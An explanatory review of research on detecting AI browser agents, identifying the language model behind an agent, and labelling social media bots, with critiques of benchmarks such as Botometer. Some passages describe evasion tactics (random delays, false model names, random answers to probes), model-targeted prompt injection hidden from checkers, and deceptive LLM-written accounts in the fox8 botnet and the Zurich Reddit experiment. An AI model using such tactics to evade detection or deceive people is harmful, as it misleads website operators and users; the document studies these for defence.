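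With browser fingerprints added, the classifier's average scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the agents used the same machines for all three tasks, so the classifier could recognise a machine it had seen in training. It would lose that advantage if someone ran Claude on a new laptop. The averages also don't show which mistakes the classifier made. For an airline that wants to keep agents out, confusing Skyvern with a customer is much worse than confusing it with Manus.

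MARK's 100% accuracy comes from 180 agent sessions and 30 human ones. The researchers left the crawlers out of the behavioural and combined tests. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last of the seven pages in all 30 of their runs, while the researchers had told the human participants to visit all seven. The behavioural features record which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could have separated those four agents from people using page visits alone. That difference may not hold on a real website, where many people leave early.

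A website operator who wants to respond during a visit has less behaviour to analyse. After three requests, MARK's combined F1 was only a little over 60%. FP-Agent's behavioural classifier needed around three minutes of activity to reach its best score, and by then most agents had finished the task. Adding browser fingerprints reduced the time needed to about one minute.

#### Who counts as a person

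The people in these studies are a narrow group. FP-Agent used undergraduates at one university, and Fayolle and colleagues served as their own human subjects, on two Linux computers. Choudhary and colleagues took their human sessions from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. Their classifier still found every agent without any features related to typing or scrolling, but it could have learned differences in how the human and agent sessions were recorded. Ordinary users also do many of the things that look suspicious in an agent. Password managers fill in forms without keystrokes, people paste their addresses, and phone users tap buttons without moving a pointer.

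A detector that makes no mistakes on a small sample could still raise many false alarms in use. FP-Agent's test set contained about 109 human sessions, and the combined classifier labelled all of them correctly. If the sessions were independent, that result would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Suppose an airline's website receives 10,000 visits, 100 of them from agents. A detector with that rate that caught all 100 agents would also flag about 267 human visits, so only 27% of the visits it flagged would be from agents. The true uncertainty is larger, because the sessions came from only 56 students and so were not all independent.

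#### Agents that change

Fingerprints also go out of date. ChatGPT agent's browser fingerprint changed during data collection for FP-Agent, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, so a rule that looks for 13 cores and Calibri may now catch nothing. Kang and colleagues tested a later ChatGPT agent, which typed its text instead of pasting it as the earlier one had. Results for Claude also differ between studies. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which tested agents on survey forms, describes Claude's typing as human-like. In FP-Agent, Claude inserted text directly unless the prompt told it to type. The cause could be a new version of Claude or a different kind of form, and in either case a detector trained on Claude's behaviour in one study might miss it in the other.

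Some agents may come to imitate people on purpose. Choudhary and colleagues' classifier detected agents even when their pointer paths looked human, but only because all the agents sent their clicks through the same automation interface. The study did not test agents that control the whole desktop, which send input by another route. *FP-Agent* concludes that current agents do not evade detection by default, but warns that typing, scrolling and pointer movement may become weaker evidence if future agents imitate people better.

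### The comparison with Cloudflare

*FP-Agent* also reports a test of Cloudflare, a defence that many websites already use. The researchers put their website behind it and switched on its two free controls for AI bots. One blocks AI crawlers as a group, and the other lets the owner block particular bots by name. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed all three tasks.

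Cloudflare stopped some requests from ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User. The ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, not from the browsers in which Claude and Comet were doing the task, so the agents carried on. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and Cloudflare probably recognised it because it declared itself.

The sevenfold difference between the results of Fayolle and colleagues' classifier and Cloudflare's is not a fair measure of their relative quality, because the researchers' classifier had trained on about 800 runs of each agent on the same website and Cloudflare's had no such training. The test also covered only Cloudflare's free tier, and the company sells more capable bot detection to paying customers. The free tool let even cURL, a simple command-line downloader, reach the test website. It appeared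 to block traffic only from known data centres, and the researchers were connecting from a university.

Cloudflare's newer product, Precursor, works more like FP-Agent. *Introducing Precursor* describes a script that collects pointer, keyboard, focus and visibility events, then checks them against one another. For example, keyboard events should occur only when a text field is active. Precursor came out after the FP-Agent test, so the one-in-seven result does not apply to it.

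### How to run a sound test

A website owner or researcher who wants to know whether a detector will work on real visitors could test it as follows.

1. Build an instrumented page with a unique address for each visitor. The FP-Agent researchers gave every visitor a random path of ten characters and refused all other requests, which kept stray crawlers out of the data and made each session's true label certain. Record individual key, scroll and pointer events, not just totals. Send the log when the visitor leaves the page, as Kang and colleagues did, so that the logging script does not add requests of its own in the middle of a session.

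2. Recruit people who resemble the website's real visitors and have them use their own devices. Include phone users and people who rely on password managers, dictation or screen readers. Hashing IP addresses, as the FP-Agent researchers did, protects privacy without putting everyone on the same laptop.

3. Give people and agents the same tasks. Add conventional scripts that run on the same automation tools as the agents, to see whether the detector can tell the two apart.

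4. Keep whole groups out of the training data. A random split of sessions puts the same people, machines and tasks on both sides. Hold out at least one task, a group of people and a set of machines, and test on each separately to see which change does the most damage.

5. Hold out agents too. Train the classifier without one of the agents, test it on that agent, and repeat this for each of the others. The classifier needs an "unknown" label for this test, and the useful results are how often it applies that label to the missing agent and how often it mistakes the agent for a person.

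6. Repeat the test after the agents' next updates without retraining the detector. The drop in its score indicates how often it will need new data.

7. Report "person or agent?" separately from "which agent?", and give results both after the first few requests and after the full visit. State the false positive rate along with the number of different people behind it. If each person contributes one session, it takes about 300 people with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

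8. Work out the precision at the website's own base rate, not at the share of agents in the test.

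## Identifying the model behind an agent

A website owner who knows a visitor is an agent may also want to know which language model makes its decisions. Typing and pointer movement reveal little about the model because they mostly come from the harness. An operator can change the harness while keeping the same model, as Kang and colleagues did. The model has more influence on decisions the harness leaves open, such as which link to follow or how to word a message.

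Harnesses and models therefore need different tests. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify agents that carry out cyberattacks. To identify the harness, one decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records what the visitor does, because harnesses differ in how long they let a command run. The decoy also exposes fake passwords and keys, which some harnesses partly blank out before the model reads them. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened key, the way it was shortened indicates which harness the agent uses. These tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. To identify the model, the researchers used the name the agent gave and samples of its writing.

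### Reading the model from its actions

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website could identify the model behind an agent from the agent's actions on the page alone. They ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, with two sets of tasks per website. A JavaScript recorder logged clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond, without changing the page or asking the agent anything.

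The recorder produces an action trace, a list of the agent's actions in order, with the time gap before each one. Suppose an agent opens a Wikipedia article, scrolls at 6 and 10 seconds, and clicks links at 18 and 30 seconds. If we don't count page loads as actions, the gaps between actions are 4, 8 and 12 seconds.

The researchers reduced each trace to 41 numerical features. In this example, the time to the first action is 6 seconds, the average gap is 8 seconds and the ratio of scrolls to clicks is 1. Other features describe how widely the clicks are spread across the screen, how often the agent goes back a page and how far it has scrolled when it leaves. The researchers then trained an XGBoost classifier to identify the model from its combination of features. XGBoost adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

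On tasks left out of training, the classifier's average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing at random among 14 models would score about 0.07. Lugoloobi and colleagues' headline claim of "up to 96%" refers to one model on one set of tasks, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, which scored 0.961 on one of the Wikipedia sets. Their full results include a slightly higher score, 0.974 for Qwen3.5-27B on the other Wikipedia set. The worst score was 0.454, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the Amazon sets. A website owner can expect something closer to the average at best.

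The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. It has no label for people, so it would assign a model to every human visitor that an earlier check failed to remove.

#### How much depends on timing

The most useful features were the variation in the gaps, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. These times depend on both the model and the computers that run it. The researchers ran nine of the models on their own hardware and reached the other five through commercial services, so the classifier could have learned some differences between services.

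The researchers checked part of this by running three open-weight models with two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other reached an average F1 of 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when trained on both. So the serving program affects the result but doesn't explain most of it. They did not vary the hardware or its location, and an observer usually knows neither.

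An operator might try to hide the model by adding random delays between actions. As the delays grew, F1 fell sharply for a classifier trained on ordinary sessions. Retraining the classifier on delayed sessions restored most of its performance. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it pressed keys like Enter.

Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the classifier's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after it was retrained. Both defences work only until the observer can collect sessions that use them and retrain on those sessions.

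### When the harness, task or model is new

The classifier did much worse when the test sessions differed from those in training:

| Training sessions | Test sessions | Models | Average F1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks | Same set of tasks | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| One set of tasks | Other set on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| One website | The other website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
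| One harness | Same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| One harness | The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

The second harness was Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness was close to useless on the other, even though the models, websites and tasks were the same. Training on sessions from both harnesses restored most of the performance. This approach helps a website owner who can run every common harness, but the study gives no reason to expect the combined classifier to work on a third harness.

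Models missing from the training data are also a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier without one of the 14 models, then measured how well it could distinguish that model's sessions from those of the other 13. They repeated this for each model and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random session from the missing model a higher "unknown" score than a random session from one of the other models. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

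Most values were above about 0.60, but 0.60 is weak. At that value, given one session from a new model and one from a model it has seen, the detector puts them in the wrong order two times in five. GPT-5.4 had the highest value, 0.84 on one Wikipedia set. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets. On those three sets, the detector tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than sessions from models it had seen. High accuracy on a fixed list of models is therefore no evidence that a classifier will detect a new one.

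New models arrive often. By November 2026, a similar study included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in place of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds, but someone must first collect new sessions. Collecting sessions for the main experiment took three days and cost $2,890 in commercial model fees.

### Asking questions

An observer who can question the model doesn't have to rely on clicks. The simplest question is "which model are you?", but when Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked it of 25 models ten times each in *CAPTA*, only 20 of the 250 answers gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o mini every time.

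*LLMmap* (2024) introduced an indirect method in which the observer sends an application a fixed set of questions that different models answer differently, and a classifier identifies the model from the answers. Later papers report that it was more than 95% accurate across 42 model versions and needed eight questions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a different task, matching modified models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first in only 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11. This doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests caution when an operator may have modified an open-weight model.

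LLMmap works on applications that accept questions, such as chatbots. An agent that visits a website to check the weather has no reason to answer unrelated questions, and may treat them as an attack. CAPTA avoids this problem by presenting its questions as a CAPTCHA that the agent must pass to get the data. The questions are multiple choice and have no right answer. For example, when asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20.

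To use the answers, the observer first asks each candidate model every question about 50 times and records how often it picks each option. Suppose a question has seven options, and model A always picked red while model B always picked blue. CAPTA adds one to every count, so that no option has a probability of zero. The probability of "red" is then 51/57, or 0.89, for model A and 1/57, or 0.02, for model B. If the visitor answers "red", that one answer favours A over B by 51 to 1. CAPTA combines the answers to all the questions,

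score(model) = Σ log P(answer | model),

and names the model with the highest score.

With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model from 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. More importantly, it worked across harnesses. Yan and colleagues tested seven models in four harnesses, including OpenClaw, using the same reference answers for all four. Accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty. With ten answers, the worst combination was Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1%, but its accuracy rose to 96.5% with thirty. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

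Collecting thirty answers took three separate interactions, so a website owner would have to know that all three came from the same agent. The agents also used a weather add-on whose instructions mentioned that verification might be required. In tests without the add-on, some agents needed their user's approval first. Operators who learn about CAPTA could tell their agents to refuse or to answer at random.

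### Reading what an agent writes

Pasquini and colleagues' decoys for identifying the model also require the agent to provide information before they release fake credentials. The agent must name its model and write short texts, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. The researchers tested 15 models on several kinds of attack.

The agents named their models correctly in 84% to 90% of runs, far more often than in Yan and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that an agent can often find its model's name in the harness's settings, whereas a model asked directly has to rely on its training. The decoys also rejected common false answers, such as the names of retired models, and let the agent try again.

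Writing was a weaker clue to the model's identity. A classifier that compared short sequences of letters identified the model correctly 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another. When the researchers left a harness out of training, accuracy fell only to 41% and 51%, so changing the harness reduces accuracy much less with writing than with clicks and scrolls.

Writing is also harder to fake than a name. In a smaller test, the researchers told six models to give a false name. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while that of the writing classifier fell only from 81% to 77%. If the declared name and the classifier disagree, an observer should treat that as a reason not to name the model.

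Customers who run an agent themselves can set it more demanding tests. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that reveal, for example, whether the agent checks its edits and how it recovers from a temporary failure. Across 24 models and three harnesses, they identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, using separate reference data for each harness. When they added models missing from the reference data, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%. The method is meant for customers who suspect a provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises. An outside observer can't use it because they can't choose the agent's tasks or read its full record.

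### Timing in encrypted traffic

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the size and timing of encrypted data packets to identify custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes, such as drawing diagrams. Its system, AgentPrint, divides each session into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A neural network then looks for patterns, such as the pause and burst of data that accompany a generated image.

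AgentPrint distinguished 50 custom GPTs with an average F1 of 0.866. For the typical GPT, F1 stayed above 0.80 when the test included GPTs outside the 50. Scores may be lower in everyday use, because AgentPrint used prompts written to trigger each GPT's special functions. When someone asks an email-writing GPT a casual health question, the traffic is much the same as in any other chat.

AgentPrint identifies the application rather than the model, and two applications with different tools and instructions can run on the same model. It also requires access to the user's Wi-Fi network or internet carrier, which a website owner doesn't have.

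### How identification can help an attacker

A website that recognises a model can also choose how to attack it. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page, hoping the agent will follow them. Different injections work on different models, so an attacker could show an injection only to visitors running a model it works on. A security researcher who checked the page with a different model would see nothing wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues also suggest that a website could give expensive models confusing pages that run up their users' bills.

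None of these studies measured how much more often an attack succeeds when the attacker knows which model the agent uses. Identifying the model takes little effort and is hard to notice. In Yan and colleagues' main test with the weather add-on, no agent refused the questions or raised a security warning.

Lugoloobi and colleagues published their code and recorded sessions, reasoning that an attacker could easily collect similar data. That argument is reasonable for sessions the researchers created themselves but less convincing for real visitors, because a public list of active agents and their models would save an attacker the work of finding targets. Researchers can usually publish the share of visits from each model instead.

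### When to report a model name

| Evidence | What the observer needs | What the observer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | A request or message that contains it | "The agent declared itself to be X" |
| Actions and timing | A script on the website, a known harness, and recent sessions from that harness on the same website | The closest match among the models tested |
| Multiple-choice answers | A service whose questions agents will answer, and recent reference answers | The closest match, or "unknown" |
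| Writing | Enough free text, and samples from each candidate model | The closest match, with lower confidence |
| Set coding tasks | Control of the harness | Whether the behaviour fits the model the provider advertises |
| Encrypted traffic | Access to the network between user and provider | The application, but not the model |

The closest match is good evidence of which model is behind an agent only if the observer has also tested how often unknown models are given that model's name. With 20 known and 5 unknown models, one setting of CAPTA correctly identified 94.7% of sessions from known models and rejected 89.9% of sessions from unknown ones. At those rates, if a website received 1,000 agent visits and half came from unknown models, CAPTA would correctly name the model in about 474 visits and give a wrong name to about 50 visits from unknown models. Nearly one in ten of the names would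 be wrong, even though the method was 99% accurate when tested only on known models.

The report should also list the candidate models, the date of the reference data and the amount of activity behind each result. If the harness is unknown, identifying the model from clicks and timing is little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues point out that even a good match is evidence about behaviour, not proof of which model ran, since a provider could train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Naming a single model may also be wrong for a long session, because some operators switch models during a task.

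## Labelling individual social media accounts as bots

An outside observer of a social network sees only public profiles, posts and links between accounts. Researchers used this material to look for automated accounts long before language models could hold a conversation. Many counted bots with a tool whose labels they had not checked, and anyone who labels AI agents the same way could repeat their mistakes.

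Labelling an account as a bot also requires a definition of "bot". *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) describes how loosely people use the word and related terms, for anything from automated accounts to recommender systems and web scrapers. Most studies also count accounts run by plain scripts as bots, such as one that posts the weather forecast, though these are not AI agents.

### How Botometer scored an account

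Botometer, launched in May 2014 as BotOrNot, was the most popular bot detector for Twitter, now called X. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a public service that uses more than 1,000 features to measure how closely an account resembles known bots.

Suppose a researcher wants to check whether an account is a bot. The account is three weeks old, has 12 followers, follows 900 people and retweets the same politician every ten minutes.

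1. Botometer requests the account's public data from Twitter's API, a service that supplies data to other programs.
2. It turns the data into numbers. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age. Others describe how often the account posts, what words it uses and which accounts it interacts with.
3. A random forest processes these numbers. This is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of labelled accounts. One tree might ask whether the account is less than two months old, then whether it posts more than 50 times a day.
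4. The trees' results are combined into a score from 0 to 1, which the website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. If 80 of 100 trees chose "bot", the score would be about 0.8.

*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) reports that four volunteers labelled some of the training accounts by hand, and that Botometer had trouble with accounts that mixed human and automated activity.

A high Botometer score means that an account resembles the bots in the training data. To count bots, researchers have to choose a cut-off and treat every account above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found that researchers chose very different cut-offs. Pew Research Center used 0.43 and concluded that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets that linked to popular websites. A study of German political parties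 used 0.76 and concluded that 9.9% of their followers were social bots. By July 2020, a Google Scholar search for the tool's two names returned 918 results. Botometer's help page advised against using an arbitrary cut-off, but many studies did so.

### Testing it on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, most of which were easy to classify. The sample included 1,018 German and American politicians, 955 bots (most of them self-declared), and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's creators had labelled. They requested a score for every account each day for three months in 2019.

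Botometer was fairly good at ranking accounts. Its AUROC, the probability that a random bot scores higher than a random person, was 0.85 overall. It was 0.93 when the people were American politicians, but only 0.76 for German politicians and German bots. Botometer's creators had reported 0.94 on their own data.

Botometer was much worse at counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied the cut-off of 0.76. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians and mainly English-language bots, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

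The results also depended on when the accounts were scored. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots had scores both above and below the cut-off, as did 7.4% of the German politicians. Two researchers who scored the same accounts a month apart could therefore publish different lists of bots.

Botometer's creators replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected all 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76 and found only one with any sign of automation, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others were nearly inactive. This answers the objection about the politicians, but the test may have understated Botometer's recall for spam or political bots. Many of the test bots were creative projects openly identified as bots, and Botometer's training data may have included few like them.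 The test also used version 3, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4 performed better overall.

### When most flagged accounts are people

A detector can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 1% of accounts are bots, and a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 95 of the 100 bots and 495 of the 9,900 people, so only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, or 16%, are bots.

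In general,

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
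| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of bots and people, as in the top row. To reach 90% precision when 1% of accounts are bots, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing it on thousands of people's accounts.

Many of these studies set out to measure the base rate itself. The detector in the example flags 5.9% of accounts when 1% are bots, and it would flag 5% if there were none. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates for that population can correct the total, but the correction doesn't show which flagged accounts belong to people.

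A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two had the same error rates and made errors independently, about 78% of the accounts flagged by both would be bots. Two detectors trained on the same labelled accounts probably make many of the same errors, so the percentage would be lower.

### Looking at the accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in unremarkable ways. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that studies based on Botometer had investigated only false positives and artefacts of the method.

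They define a social bot narrowly, as an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion, so an automated news feed would not count. They also looked only at accounts that studies had flagged. Their result is strong evidence against those studies' labels, but it doesn't show that Twitter had no social bots, because a detector with poor precision can also miss real ones.

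Gallwitz and Kreil give two more reasons to be cautious about the earlier test. The estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots came from an older version of Botometer, and nobody had checked those results by hand. If the true share was 1%, precision at the 0.76 cut-off would fall from 59% to about 8%, based on Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's overall figures. Botometer's false positive rate for members of the US Congress had also dropped suddenly in May 2019, from 47% to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its creators had added those accounts to the training data. If so, the high AUROC for American politicians is weak evidence of how well Botometer classifies accounts outside its training data.

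### Why the benchmarks looked so good

Detectors often scored close to 100% on benchmarks, the public sets of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and compare them. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues found that very simple decision trees, trained to classify accounts using at most four questions in a row, did almost as well as the best published detectors.

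Checking whether an account has used the word "earthquake" is enough to tell bots from people with 98% accuracy on a popular benchmark from 2017. The people in the benchmark came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all tweeted about earthquakes. A complex detector trained on these accounts could learn the same accidental difference, and its users might never notice.

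Other benchmarks had similar flaws. On TwiBot-20, classifying accounts solely by whether they were verified was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best detector. The dataset's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On a benchmark from 2011, an account's creation date was an important clue, probably because the researchers had collected spam accounts that were still active, and Twitter tended to remove such accounts quickly.

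Bots seem harder to recognise than this, because detectors trained on some benchmarks often do poorly on others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of ten benchmarks and tested them on the one left out. In seven of the ten cases, balanced accuracy, which gives bots and people equal weight, was between 0.52 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.50. The other three results were better, but they involved benchmarks that shared data or collection methods with the training set. The researchers also trained forests on one benchmark at a time, using at most four features, such as the number of followers, and tested them on another. These forests usually did no better than guessing, and using every feature that the two benchmarks shared made little difference. A detector with a thousand features might still do somewhat better.

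Human labels may also be biased. Hays and colleagues took the benchmarks' labels as correct, but they cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on those labels could learn to flag accounts for expressing opinions the labellers disagreed with.

### The case for Botometer

Botometer's creators warned in their original paper that its reported accuracy probably overstated future performance because the training data were old. They also argue, in a passage that *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reproduces, that other researchers have extensively validated the tool "in the field". Most of the examples are studies that used Botometer to find bots or to separate them from people. These studies show that researchers trusted the tool, but a study validates it only if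 someone checked the labels by other means.

Version 4 was a more substantial answer, replacing the single classifier with several, each trained on one type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. Hays and colleagues tested the assumption behind this design, that each benchmark represents a general type. A short decision tree could identify, with 97% accuracy, which of seven benchmarks a spam account came from. The spammers therefore differed considerably between benchmarks, and a classifier trained on all seven could still fail on an eighth.

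There is more agreement about what researchers should do. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide that recommends Botometer, says the most accurate approach is to label a batch of accounts from the population under study and train a classifier on them, though it acknowledges that this is often impractical. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also think Botometer can be useful if people check its results by hand.

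### Fox8, the botnet that posted its refusals

Repeated stock phrases used to be one clue that an account was a bot, but bots that use language models no longer have to repeat them. In early 2023, some accounts still revealed themselves by posting a model's refusal messages. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

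Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts in their results that did so and named the network fox8 after one of the websites. The accounts followed one another, replied to one another and posted stolen selfies. Most promoted cryptocurrency, and many had profiles more than seven years old.

This way of finding bots creates two kinds of selection bias. It finds careless operators, because a careful one can filter out refusal messages with a simple keyword search. It also distorts the picture of what the bots post. About 81% of the 1,205 revealing tweets were refusals to produce harmful or hateful content, but those are the requests a model is most likely to refuse. The revealing tweets made up less than 1% of the tweets collected from the botnet, and they can't show how much of the rest was harmful.

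Botometer, which Menczer helped create, detected almost none of the accounts when the threshold was the midpoint of its scale. Its creators had trained it before ChatGPT existed. Yang and Menczer say that even experts could not easily recognise the accounts one at a time. The network's shared links and dense connections were better evidence, but they are signs of coordination, which an AI agent acting alone would not show.

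A detector for AI-written text gave more promising results in testing but appeared to mislabel many ordinary accounts. The researchers ran each account's tweets through OpenAI's text classifier and averaged the scores. On equal numbers of fox8 bots and people, the best cut-off gave an F1 of 0.84. Applied to 1,986 random accounts that posted in English, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. When the researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few looked suspicious. Short posts caused many of the errors, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

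Fox8 is clear evidence that a malicious botnet used language models, but not that its 1,140 accounts were independent AI agents. Yang and Menczer think a program with preset rules decided when each account posted, replied or retweeted, while ChatGPT wrote the text.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Reddit users had a chance to notice more careful accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not tell the users or the moderators. Some comments included claims of personal experience, such as surviving sexual assault.

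The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed others. The researchers' draft paper reported that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the accounts, and it banned the rest.

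The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious. The forum's rules discourage users from accusing one another of bad faith, and someone who suspects a bot can just move on. The researchers also said they had reviewed every comment before posting it, so the study did not test agents running unsupervised. Reddit did not explain in its statement how it found the accounts. It could have used login addresses or other platform records that users never see, so its partial success doesn't mean an outsider could have done the same.

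### Newer detectors

Three studies from 2026 report better ways to label accounts, but only one tested them on bots outside existing datasets.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile data, posting patterns and estimates of whether AI wrote the tweets. The detector reached 98.5% accuracy on the fox8 accounts and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots. With profile data alone, accuracy stayed at 98.5% on fox8 and rose to 99.0% on BotSim-24.

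Profiles alone do suspiciously well. All the fox8 bots came from one network, and their profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, while the human accounts came from older datasets collected years before ChatGPT. A classifier could separate the two groups by topic or date without learning anything general about language models, much as earlier classifiers could rely on "earthquake". Wang and colleagues also split the accounts at random, so bots from the same network appeared in both training and testing. Testing on a different botnet would show whether the detector had learned more than the traits of fox8.

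Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, argues that detectors should rely on facts that a language model can't rewrite, such as an account's age and number of followers. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, a classifier that used only these features had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more human, the text classifier performed worse. The account-history classifier performed the same, as it had to, because it doesn't use the text of tweets.

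The principle is sensible, but these accounts are a poor test of it. They date from 2017 and 2018, and the experiment used no language models. About 46% of the people were verified, and they had gained an average of 741 followers a day, so many must have been public figures. That made the classifier's task easier than telling a bot from an ordinary person with 80 followers. X has since introduced paid verification, so a verified badge is now much weaker evidence that an account is human. Operators can also buy old accounts, and the age of many fox8 profiles would have made them look human. Katyal also tried the classifier on 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, but could not measure its accuracy without labels.

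La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used a social network built for experiments. It had 80 bots and 225 human accounts, though only 86 of the human participants were active. The bots had learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to spread opinions without being caught by a detector. They were adaptive, but no language model controlled them.

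Existing detectors did badly on these unfamiliar bots. Two detectors, each trained on three older benchmarks in turn, were between 39% and 56% accurate. One of them flagged every account and had a precision of 51%, so about half of the accounts in the comparison must have been bots. Only 26% of accounts on the whole platform were bots, so the detectors' precision would have been lower there.

Participants who reported suspicious accounts did somewhat better as a group, with 67% precision and 51% recall. Those figures depend on giving more weight to reports from participants who had identified bots accurately, and the researchers could calculate that accuracy only because they knew which accounts were bots. Even so, 38 of the 80 bots received no reports.

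La Gatta and colleagues then retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment and combined them with the human reports. The most precise combination had 87% precision and 68% recall, compared with 83% and 68% without the reports. Most of the improvement over the original detectors therefore came from retraining on the same kind of bot, which an observer can do only after identifying some of those bots. The study also reports an F1 of 0.801 for another combination, but the precision and recall it lists for that combination give 0.743.

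### Less data to check against

Researchers keep using old Twitter data partly because new data are hard to get. Twitter ended free API access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find similar botnets. Katyal could not compare the account-history classifier with Botometer, because Botometer needs live data that nobody can recover for accounts archived years earlier.

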